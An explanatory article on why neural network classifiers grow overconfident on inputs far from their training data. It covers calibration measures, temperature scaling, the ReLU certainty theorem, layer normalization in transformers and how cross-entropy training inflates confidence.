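# Why neural networks grow overconfident far from their training data

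## What does it mean for a neural network to be overconfident?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into a thousand kinds of object or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. It also outputs a probability for the class it chooses, and other parts of a system may act on that number. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the network that detects obstructions is unsure. A network is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than the rate at which its answers are right. The problem is most troubling for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a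 network can assign near-certain probability to an answer that nothing in its training supports.

### From input to confidence

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier as two functions applied in turn. The first turns the input into features, a list of numbers that training has shaped to help tell the classes apart. The second, usually a single layer, computes from the features one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

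pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence, and the class it belongs to is the network's answer. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 67%. Multiplying every logit by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which keeps the ranking of the classes the same but raises the confidence to 99.3%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and anything that scales up those differences moves the confidence towards 100%.

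An ordinary classifier's probabilities always sum to one over its classes, which do not include "none of these". A network that distinguishes cats from dogs must divide its probability between cat and dog even when the picture shows an airplane, so its confidence cannot fall below 50%. With a thousand classes, the minimum is 0.1%. Li and colleagues point out that the network may even label the airplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, since training did not require it to learn what separates either from airplanes.

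A single confidence figure also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the input, such as a handwritten stroke that may be a 1 or a 7, and more examples would not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Low confidence may reflect either. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, and Li and colleagues looked at those that contain objects from several classes. Networks trained on ImageNet were markedly less certain about these photographs than about others in the collection, even though they are ordinary members of it. Scores based on the networks' uncertainty barely separated them from pictures of unknown classes, reaching about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

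### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated network gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of predictions, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. With n predictions in all and nₘ of them in group m,

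ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Take ten predictions that fall into two groups:

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 2 | 60% | 1 | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Higher confidence | 8 | 95% | 6 | 75% | 20 points | 16 points |

The ECE is 2 + 16 = 18 points, or 0.18. Both groups here are overconfident, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because the formula takes absolute values. If both low-confidence answers had been right, that group would have been underconfident by 40 points and the ECE would have risen to 24 points.

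Neural networks can be overconfident or underconfident on familiar data. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and found that it was overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%. A much older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%. Some newer image networks are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a recent design, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, but its confidence was too low, with an ECE of 9.4%.

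Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it is unreliable on small test sets. Even a perfect ECE doesn't mean a model is useful. If 30% of patients in a population have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% chance of having it is calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have it.

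The standard way to correct a network's confidence after training is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T. An engineer fits T on labelled examples held out of training. In the example above, T = 5 turns the logits 10, 5 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 67%. A T below 1 raises confidence. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's from 9.4% to 1.6%.

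These improvements are large, but they hold for data of the kind used to fit T. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, held-out and test examples all come from one distribution. The definition of calibration also depends on this assumption, since the probability in the formula is an average over some population of inputs and labels. Inputs that never occur in that population contribute nothing to the average. Two networks could agree on every ordinary photograph while one gives television static a confidence of 10% and the other 99.9%. They would have the same ECE on held-out photographs, and an engineer would fit the same temperature to both.

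A network can become overconfident even on classes it was trained to recognize. Suppose a network is right on 80 of every 100 scans to which it assigns 80% confidence, and then the hospital buys a new scanner whose images the network classifies less accurately. If it still assigns 80% confidence but is now right on only 55 of every 100 scans, it is no longer calibrated, even though its weights haven't changed. To apply a calibration result to new data, we must also assume or measure how confidence relates to accuracy on those data.

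### Three senses of "far from the training data"

Researchers use the word "far" for at least three different situations, and the right behaviour differs between them.

The most mathematical way to define "far from the training data" is to multiply an input x by a number α and let α grow towards infinity. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) treats low confidence in this limit as a minimal requirement for any classifier, meaning that each of K classes should end up with a probability near 1/K. This requirement assumes that the training data carry no information about the distant region, which is not true of every task. For example, a classifier that sorts parcels into light and heavy should become more certain as the weight increases. Hein and colleagues also note that the requirement does not apply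 literally to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

In the second sense, the input comes from a shifted or different source. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is any input from a source other than that of the training data, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the data the network is used on, where the task's labels may still apply. Roschewitz and colleagues studied shifts that include new mammography scanners, different staining protocols for tissue samples and photographs from other locations. A mammogram from a new scanner still has a correct reading, whereas none of the cat-and-dog network's labels is correct for a picture of an airplane.

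In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) say that a model's confidence should fall as its accuracy falls when the labels still apply, so that it stays calibrated. They say it should spread its probability widely over the classes when no label applies.

A blurred photograph shows why the second rule cannot replace the first. Suppose a thousand-class network still names the right object 70% of the time at a certain level of blur. Its confidence should then average 70%. An even spread would put 0.1% on every class, which is underconfident by almost 70 points and discards an answer that is usually right. For a picture of static, no answer is right, so accuracy is zero and even 0.1% is strictly too high, though it is the lowest confidence softmax allows.

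Training a network towards an even spread of probability can lower its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained another with additional unrelated images, rewarding an even spread on those images. The second network was better at flagging most kinds of unknown object, but its accuracy on shifted pictures of known objects was more than 10% lower.

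*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) records a real test with a blurred photograph. Claude, a language model that also accepts images, was asked where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. As the blur increased, the model kept answering Kyoto while its stated confidence fell from 90% to 80%, 75% and 70%, which is roughly the desired pattern. At the next level of blur, it answered Lake Como in Italy, with 75% confidence. This is one photograph, and stated confidence is different from a softmax probability, but the last step is an example of overconfidence because the model's confidence rose when its answer became wrong.

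Some researchers reserve "OOD" for inputs that contain no known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) take this stricter view in *In or Out?* because pictures used as "unknown" inputs for ImageNet networks often contain ImageNet objects. They inspected 400 random pictures from each of several such collections, and in one collection of scenes and places, 59.5% of the pictures contained an ImageNet object. One strong network gave high confidence to a picture of an empty desert road because it had correctly recognised a pole beside the road, but the standard test counted this as an error. High confidence on a picture from an "unknown" collection is therefore evidence of overconfidence only if somebody has checked that the picture contains no known class.

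The third sense concerns language models, where a question can be unfamiliar even if its wording is ordinary. "In which year was this person born?" is worded the same way for a famous physicist and a nineteenth-century village mayor, but the question about the mayor is unfamiliar if the model did not learn the mayor's birth year in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. An ideal model would decline to answer or give any particular year low confidence. The probability should be spread over plausible years. Spreading it evenly over all the model's outputs would also be wrong here, because a language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), and equal probability on every token would produce gibberish.

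With language models, "confidence" can refer to the probability of the tokens in the answer, to how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, or to a number the model states in words. These three measures may disagree.

### Early observations

Concern about overconfidence predates modern deep learning. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that a classifier should average its predictions over the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data, rather than rely on the single best setting of the weights. If two settings fit the data equally well, and for some new input one gives a class 99% and the other 5%, the average is 52%. MacKay proposed a simple approximation to this average, which "moderates" the outputs of the most probable network, and reported that it improved performance. Averaging accounts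 for epistemic uncertainty because, where the data have not settled the weights, plausible settings can disagree, which lowers confidence.

Two papers from December 2014 made the problem widely known for deep networks. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters images at random and keeps those that a network scores highest. It produced "fooling images" that mean nothing to a person but that the network assigns to a class with near certainty. A network trained on handwritten digits reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 rounds. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool by altering pixels one by one: the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was only 21.59%, although 45 classes passed 99%. When the algorithm instead drew images with a method that favours symmetry and repetition,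 the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of the ImageNet images did contain some trace of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. This fits the account of the cat-and-dog network, since training favors features that tell classes apart, and a picture can have those features without showing the object. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network with the fooling images as a separate class, but evolution found new images that fooled it. *SPOOF* (2025) describes a much simpler search that changes a few pixels at a time and produces almost empty images that even newer classifiers label with high confidence.

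Searching for images that make a network overconfident shows that they exist, but not how common they are. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested random noise instead. A network trained on handwritten digits was given 10,000 noise images, and an error was counted whenever it assigned any digit a probability above 50%. The network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A model with no hidden layers erred on 59.8%, so depth was not the whole cause. An RBF network, whose scores shrink with distance from stored reference points, made no errors.

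The noise in this experiment was far from the training data in two ways. It came from a different source than the digits, and it was also large. The digits' pixel values lie between 0 and 1, while about two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside that range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the size was important because models built from linear parts give more extreme outputs the further an input lies from the data, so larger inputs lead to more confidence. Hein and colleagues later proved a precise version of this for ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and their input.

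## Why do ReLU networks approach certainty as inputs move away?

If we multiply almost any input to a ReLU network by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved this for every ReLU classifier that meets one mild condition. Their proof relies on the shape of the function that the network computes and not on the training data, so the result holds however well the network performs on its task.

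### A function made of flat pieces

We can call a hidden unit of a ReLU network "on" when the sum of its weighted inputs and a constant is positive, and "off" when the unit outputs zero. The function bends only where a unit switches. Between switches, the units that are off contribute nothing and the units that are on just pass on their sums, so the whole network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. The logit of class k is then

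zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

where vₖ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and aₖ is a constant. Inputs that turn on the same units share the same slopes and constants, and together they form a linear region.

The number of linear regions is finite, since N hidden units allow at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off. Every region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Within a region, the condition for each unit to stay on or off is a linear inequality, which keeps the input on one side of a flat boundary. If two points are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is the line between them, and this holds for all N boundaries.

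Many image networks have the same form. Convolutions, average pooling and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) are linear operations. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, only adds more flat pieces. The theorem therefore covers simpler designs as well as ResNets, a widely used family of image networks with skip connections.

### The theorem and its proof

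As the factor α grows, the scaled input αx moves along a ray, which is a straight line that starts at the origin, passes through x and continues to infinity. The theorem says that for almost every x there is a class k whose probability tends to 1:

pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

"Almost every" means the exceptions take up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a plane. The condition is that no two classes have the same list of slopes in a linear region. Hein and colleagues state this condition for all regions, but their proof uses it only for the outer regions, which extend to infinity.

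The first step is to show that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and remain there.

In that last region, the slopes and constants no longer change. The lead of class k over a rival class l is the difference between their logits:

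gₗ(α) = α (vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

Let k be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray. For every other class l, the first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed, so k's lead grows without bound. The exception is an exact tie for the fastest rise, which requires (vₖ − vₗ) · x = 0. Because the slopes in vₖ and vₗ differ, this equation holds only on a flat slice of the input space with no volume.

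The last step puts these leads into softmax. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(zₖ) gives

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−gₗ))

where the sum runs over the rivals. As every lead grows, every exponential shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1. It does so quickly. With two classes, a lead of 4.6 gives 99% confidence and a lead of 9.2 gives 99.99%, so each further 2.3 units of lead removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

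The winning class depends only on the slopes in the outer region, and may differ from the network's answer for the original x. The theorem does not establish whether that class is correct, though it can be, as in a network that sorts parcels by weight. Hein and colleagues also prove that RBF networks tend towards an even spread of probability across classes far from the data, so softmax does not make certainty there unavoidable.

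### An example and an exception

Suppose a network has a single input x and two classes, and its logits in the outer region on the right are 2x and x + 1. The lead of the first class is x − 1. If all the training examples lay between 0 and 3, the network has seen nothing that could justify the confidence in the lower rows of this table:

| x | Logits | Lead | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
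|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 10 and 6 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 22 and 12 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 21 | 42 and 22 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

The last column shows why temperature scaling cannot stop confidence from approaching 1. A temperature of 2 halves every logit, so the network needs twice the lead to reach the same confidence. It reaches 0.99995 at x = 21 instead of x = 11. A temperature of 100 would move that point to x = 1,001, but confidence would still tend to 1. Hein and colleagues add that letting the classifier reject uncertain inputs doesn't help either, because it assigns these inputs high confidence.

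The condition about slopes matters. Consider a network with logits ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 0. Between 0 and 1, the first logit rises from 0 to 1. Above 1, the second unit turns on and cancels the growth, since x − (x − 1) = 1. Both logits then have a slope of zero, so the first logit's lead stays at 1 and the confidence is 0.73 at both x = 2 and x = 2,000,000.

This exception requires exact cancellation. If training had set the second unit's weight to 0.99 instead of 1, the first logit would be 0.01x + 0.99 for x above 1. The lead would reach 10.99 at x = 1,000, and the confidence would exceed 0.9999. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network having identical slopes unless its output is constant. They also say that nobody knows how to make training produce identical slopes, though doing so would be an attractive way to avoid the problem.

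### How far is far enough?

The theorem guarantees that some factor α is large enough but doesn't give its size. The result would matter little in practice if the outer regions began a million times further out than any realistic input. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives evidence that they can begin much closer. In its experiments, the predictions of ReLU networks that had learned curved functions became nearly straight lines almost as soon as the input left the training range. The paper also proves that, for two-layer networks, predictions converge quickly to a straight line along any direction from the origin. These networks predicted numbers instead of classes, but a classifier's logits come from the same kind of function.

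Hein and colleagues measured how far an input must move before a classifier becomes nearly certain. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then made images of random pixel values and searched for the smallest factor that, multiplied by the pixel values, raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factors over 10,000 trials were moderate: 1.5 for MNIST (a 50% increase in brightness), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

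Most of the enlarged images have pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 1, so in a second version of the test Hein and colleagues clipped the values to that range. With a scaling factor of 8, about seven eighths of the values in a clipped image are at the maximum, so it is mostly white with darker specks. The theorem does not cover these images, but for every training set the networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them.

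Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on valid images that belonged to none of the classes. Some came from other datasets, and others were noise that they blurred and then stretched to full contrast. They also optimised noise images to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3.

| Training set | Its own test images | Another collection | Noise | Optimised noise |
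|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (SVHN) | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (SVHN) | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Confidence spread evenly across the labels would be 10% each in the first three rows and 1% in the last. The networks were less confident on unfamiliar images than on their own test images, but still far too confident, since no label was correct. The theorem does not explain the middle columns, because none of those images is far enough away for the proof to apply. The last column shows that even where a network is only moderately confident about noise, it gives a near-certain answer for a similar input.

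### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence by training on noise as well as real images. Half of each training batch was noise, and the training penalised any confidence on it. In the stronger version, an optimiser first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, and the penalty was applied to the altered image. This cut average confidence on optimised noise from 100% to 11.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.0% to 26.3% for SVHN, without raising the test error, but confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 76.4%. In the scaling test, confidence still approached certainty. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose to 3.0 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, 49.8 for SVHN and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, and remained 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training had made the slopes in the outer regions more alike, enormously so for MNIST, but not equal, and any remaining difference eventually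 produces certainty as the input is scaled up.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in a more recent network in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. An ordinary 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 84.22% on SVHN and 98.90% on optimised noise. Their remedy trains the classifier on ambiguous pictures instead of noise. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, turns each training picture into a point in a smaller space. Optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost, then divides that space into one cell per point. Where neighbouring cells belong to very dissimilar pictures, the method blends the two and decodes the result into a picture with features of both. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly across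 the classes for these blends.

With this training, average confidence fell to 13.18% on SVHN and 26.42% on optimised noise. It was still 64.79% on CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training pictures. Test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.79% to 7.52%, about 30% more mistakes, although Tang and colleagues describe the method as keeping accuracy intact. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. A 50-layer ResNet's average confidence on five collections of other photographs ranged from 35.84% to 48.33% without the method and from 31.01% to 45.78% with it. Some of that confidence may be justified, since such collections often contain ImageNet objects.

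Tang and colleagues also tested the stronger version of noise training. It lowered confidence on optimised noise to 10.00%, but confidence on SVHN was still 82.16%, compared with the 26.3% that Hein and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, so the benefit of noise training for real pictures seems to depend on such details. Neither form of training changes the kind of function a ResNet computes, so the theorem still applies.

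To remove the limit, engineers have to change the network's form. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, add a second network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input comes from the same source as the training data. They combine it with the classifier's own probability cₖ(x) for each of K classes:

pₖ(x) = q(x) cₖ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

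When q is near zero, every class has a probability near 1/K, whatever the classifier's logits are. With ten classes and q = 0.02, the confidence cannot exceed 0.02 + 0.098, or about 12%. To make q fall with distance, Meinke and colleagues allow only negative weights in the last layer of the second network. The ReLU units before that layer never output a negative number, so increasing their outputs can only lower q. The classifier is still a ReLU network and still approaches certainty, but the formula keeps the final confidence low.

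### Inputs with and without a ceiling

Pixel values have a limited range, so a valid picture can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. Researchers therefore have to measure how confident networks are on such pictures, as in the table above, and on some strange pictures confidence falls.

Other inputs can increase without limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) studied networks that predict a patient's stage of disease from a brain scan and a date. The scan stays within its normal range, but the date keeps increasing. They extended the theorem to this case. If the scan is fixed, it contributes a constant to each unit in the first layer, which can be added to the unit's bias. The result is a ReLU network with time as its only input, so the original proof applies.

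Hoffmann and Klein carry the condition about slopes over unchanged, but it has to be slightly stronger here: the slopes must differ in the input that grows. Suppose the logits are 2m + t and m + t, where m is a measurement from the scan and t is time. The two lists of slopes differ, as the original theorem requires, but the first logit exceeds the second by m at every date, so confidence doesn't change as t grows.

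Their data show how such a network behaves at realistic distances. They trained an ordinary ReLU network on scans from 2005 to 2008. Its ECE was 0.10 on other scans from those years, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. The last two groups are small, with 92 and 11 scans. The increase is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the predictions also became much worse, which would have raised the ECE sharply even if confidence had stayed the same. A measure of accuracy that weights the three disease stages equally fell from 48.58% to about 6%.

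The same doubt applies to their simulation, in which a network adapted its last layer to each artificial patient's history. The network was badly overconfident outside the training period, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 14% and its ECE was 0.64. But ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at most 78%, well below the certainty that the theorem predicts in the limit.

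### Normalization and newer architectures

Most modern networks contain layers that rescale their features, and whether the proof still works depends on the kind of rescaling. Batch normalization, which is common in ResNets, subtracts an average from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. It computes these from the current batch during training but uses fixed, stored values at test time. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another is a linear operation with an offset, so the network still consists of flat pieces and the theorem still holds.

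Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth curve such as GELU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. These networks have no exactly flat pieces, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem does not automatically extend to them. The GELU network measured in that paper grew in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other.

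GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. In a network without layer normalization, later layers can magnify this difference only by fixed factors set by the weights. The logits of a GELU network therefore stay within a constant distance of those of a ReLU network with the same weights. If one logit's lead over the others grows without limit in the ReLU network, it also does so in the GELU network, and the confidence tends to 1 in both.

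Layer normalization is different because it computes the average and standard deviation from each input's own features. The features 1 and 3 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1 and 1. If we multiply the features by ten, the average and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so 10 and 30 become −1 and 1 as well. Layer normalization therefore discards the overall size of the features, which is what grows in the proof. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states more generally that the output always lies on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere of fixed size.

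Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, usually apply a normalization of this type just before the layer that computes the logits. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that this final step limits the values the output layer receives. Normalizing only earlier in the network is not enough, because skip connections can carry large values around the normalization.

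With d features, the normalized list has a length of at most √d before the layer applies its learned scale and offset. The output layer multiplies this list by fixed weights, so the lead cannot exceed a certain constant for any input. Confidence therefore has a maximum below 1, and the argument of Hein and colleagues does not carry over to a standard transformer. It also fails for a language model because the input is a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be multiplied by ever larger numbers.

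In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small networks with two hidden layers to predict the values of a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalization, the predictions continued in a straight line beyond the data. With a single normalization layer anywhere in the network, they soon levelled off. The researchers also prove that, for idealised networks of infinite width, the average prediction has a limit after training. They note that levelling off can be a mistake, since some trends do continue.

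A limit on the logits does not guarantee low confidence, because the limit may be very high. Suppose a transformer has 768 features, the learned scale of its final normalization is 1, and the output weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 1. One class's logit can then exceed the other's by about √768, or 27.7, which gives the other class a probability of less than one in a trillion. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) shows that softmax applied after layer normalization approaches an all-or-nothing output as the number of features grows. Larger output weights have the same effect. Ziomek and colleagues show that, for any limit, some of the networks that fit a training set equally well have weights that allow larger outputs. The maximum confidence of a normalized network therefore depends on the weights it learns in training.

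## How does training with cross-entropy inflate confidence?

The limit that Hein and colleagues proved holds for any ReLU network whose slopes differ between classes. How soon the network becomes nearly certain depends on how steep training makes those slopes. Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, scaling up its logits lowers this loss further and raises its confidence without changing any of its answers.

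### Why larger logits lower the loss

For one training example, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples.

The table below shows the effect of multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by a common factor. The last column applies when the first class is correct in 80% of cases and the second in the other 20%.

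| Factor | Logits | Confidence | Loss if first class is correct | Loss if second class is correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 1.01 |

The network chooses the first class in every row. If that class is always correct, multiplying the logits by a larger factor always lowers the loss, which reaches zero only when the logits are infinite. If the network is sometimes wrong, the loss on its errors grows roughly in proportion to the factor, so the average loss is lowest at some finite factor. If the network makes no errors on its training examples, those examples can't be used to find that factor.

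Guo and colleagues note that cross-entropy, averaged over the whole population, is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Minimizing it can therefore produce well-calibrated models, including some language models before fine-tuning. Overconfidence comes from minimizing the loss on a finite set of examples that the network can fit perfectly. Suppose that 80% of handwritten strokes of a certain shape are 1s and the rest are 7s. A calibrated network would give such a stroke an 80% chance of being a 1. But a large network can lower its training loss by learning to tell the individual training images apart and giving each one its own label with near certainty.

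Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, separate the scale of the logits from their pattern by treating the list of logits z as an arrow with a length and a direction:

z = ‖z‖ · u, where ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_K²)

and u is an arrow of length 1. The logits 2, 1 and 0 have a length of 2.24 and a direction of (0.89, 0.45, 0). Multiplying them by five raises the length to 11.2 and leaves the direction alone. The network's answer depends only on the direction, but its confidence depends on both.

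The length of the logit vector is only a rough guide to confidence. The vector (12, 11, 10) is much longer than (2, 1, 0), but softmax gives both the same probabilities because their logits differ by the same amounts.

### How the weights grow during training

The pressure towards larger logits never disappears, but it weakens quickly. With two classes, if the correct class's logit exceeds the other by g, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)). When g is large, the loss falls at a rate of about exp(−g) as g increases. If training raised g at this rate, exp(g) would grow by about one unit per unit of time, so g would grow as the logarithm of time.

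Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear classifiers behave this way. Their theorem covers gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on its correct side. After t steps, the weights are

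w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed list of weights and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of w(t) therefore grows without limit, while its direction settles on that of ŵ, which gives the boundary with the widest margin between itself and the nearest training examples. For those nearest examples, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the lead, removing nine tenths of the remaining doubt. Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for more than two classes.

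The theorem applies to deep networks only in special cases, for example when the features entering the last layer have stopped changing and are separable. To see whether an ordinary network behaves similarly, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 far longer than usual, without any penalty on its weights:

| Passes through the training data | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
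|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

On held-out pictures, the network made fewer errors, but its loss more than doubled. If its errors account for nearly all of that loss, the average loss per error rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 means the network gave the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

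Soudry and colleagues regard the rising loss as harmless, since the weights have only grown larger and the boundary may still be improving. They advise using the held-out error to decide how long to train. That is sensible if a system uses only the network's answers. If it also uses the probabilities, the larger weights make them overconfident, which the error rate doesn't measure.

### Better accuracy, worse probabilities

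Guo and colleagues had observed the same split between loss and error in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the data, they reduced the step size tenfold, and both loss and error on test images dropped. The loss then began to rise while the error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was gaining accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

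Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider ResNets made fewer errors but had a higher ECE. Adding batch normalization to a six-layer network slightly improved its accuracy but worsened its calibration. They say they cannot claim causality from these comparisons. The results fit the account above, though, since a network that fits its training set more easily has more training left in which to enlarge the logits.

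In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes and looked at which pictures caused the test loss to rise. After pass 150, the average test loss rose only because of the misclassified pictures, while the loss on correctly classified pictures continued to fall. The network was becoming more confident about both groups, and its ECE rose over the same period.

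Mukhoti and colleagues also tracked the length of the last layer's weights. In the cross-entropy network, it was at first shorter than in networks trained with focal loss, an alternative to cross-entropy, but it became longer between passes 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. The timing supports the idea that growing weights inflate confidence, although it doesn't rule out other causes within the network. Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Choosing the version of the cross-entropy network with the best calibration on held-out pictures improved test ECE, but test error was significantly higher.

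Classifiers trained in the usual way are still extremely confident. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured three ResNets as part of a study on protecting models from being copied:

| Data | Classes | Median confidence | Median lead over the runner-up | Pictures with a lead below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 99.999% | 14.4 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.4% | 5.5 | 13.4% |
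| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 99.96% | 8.3 | 9.4% |

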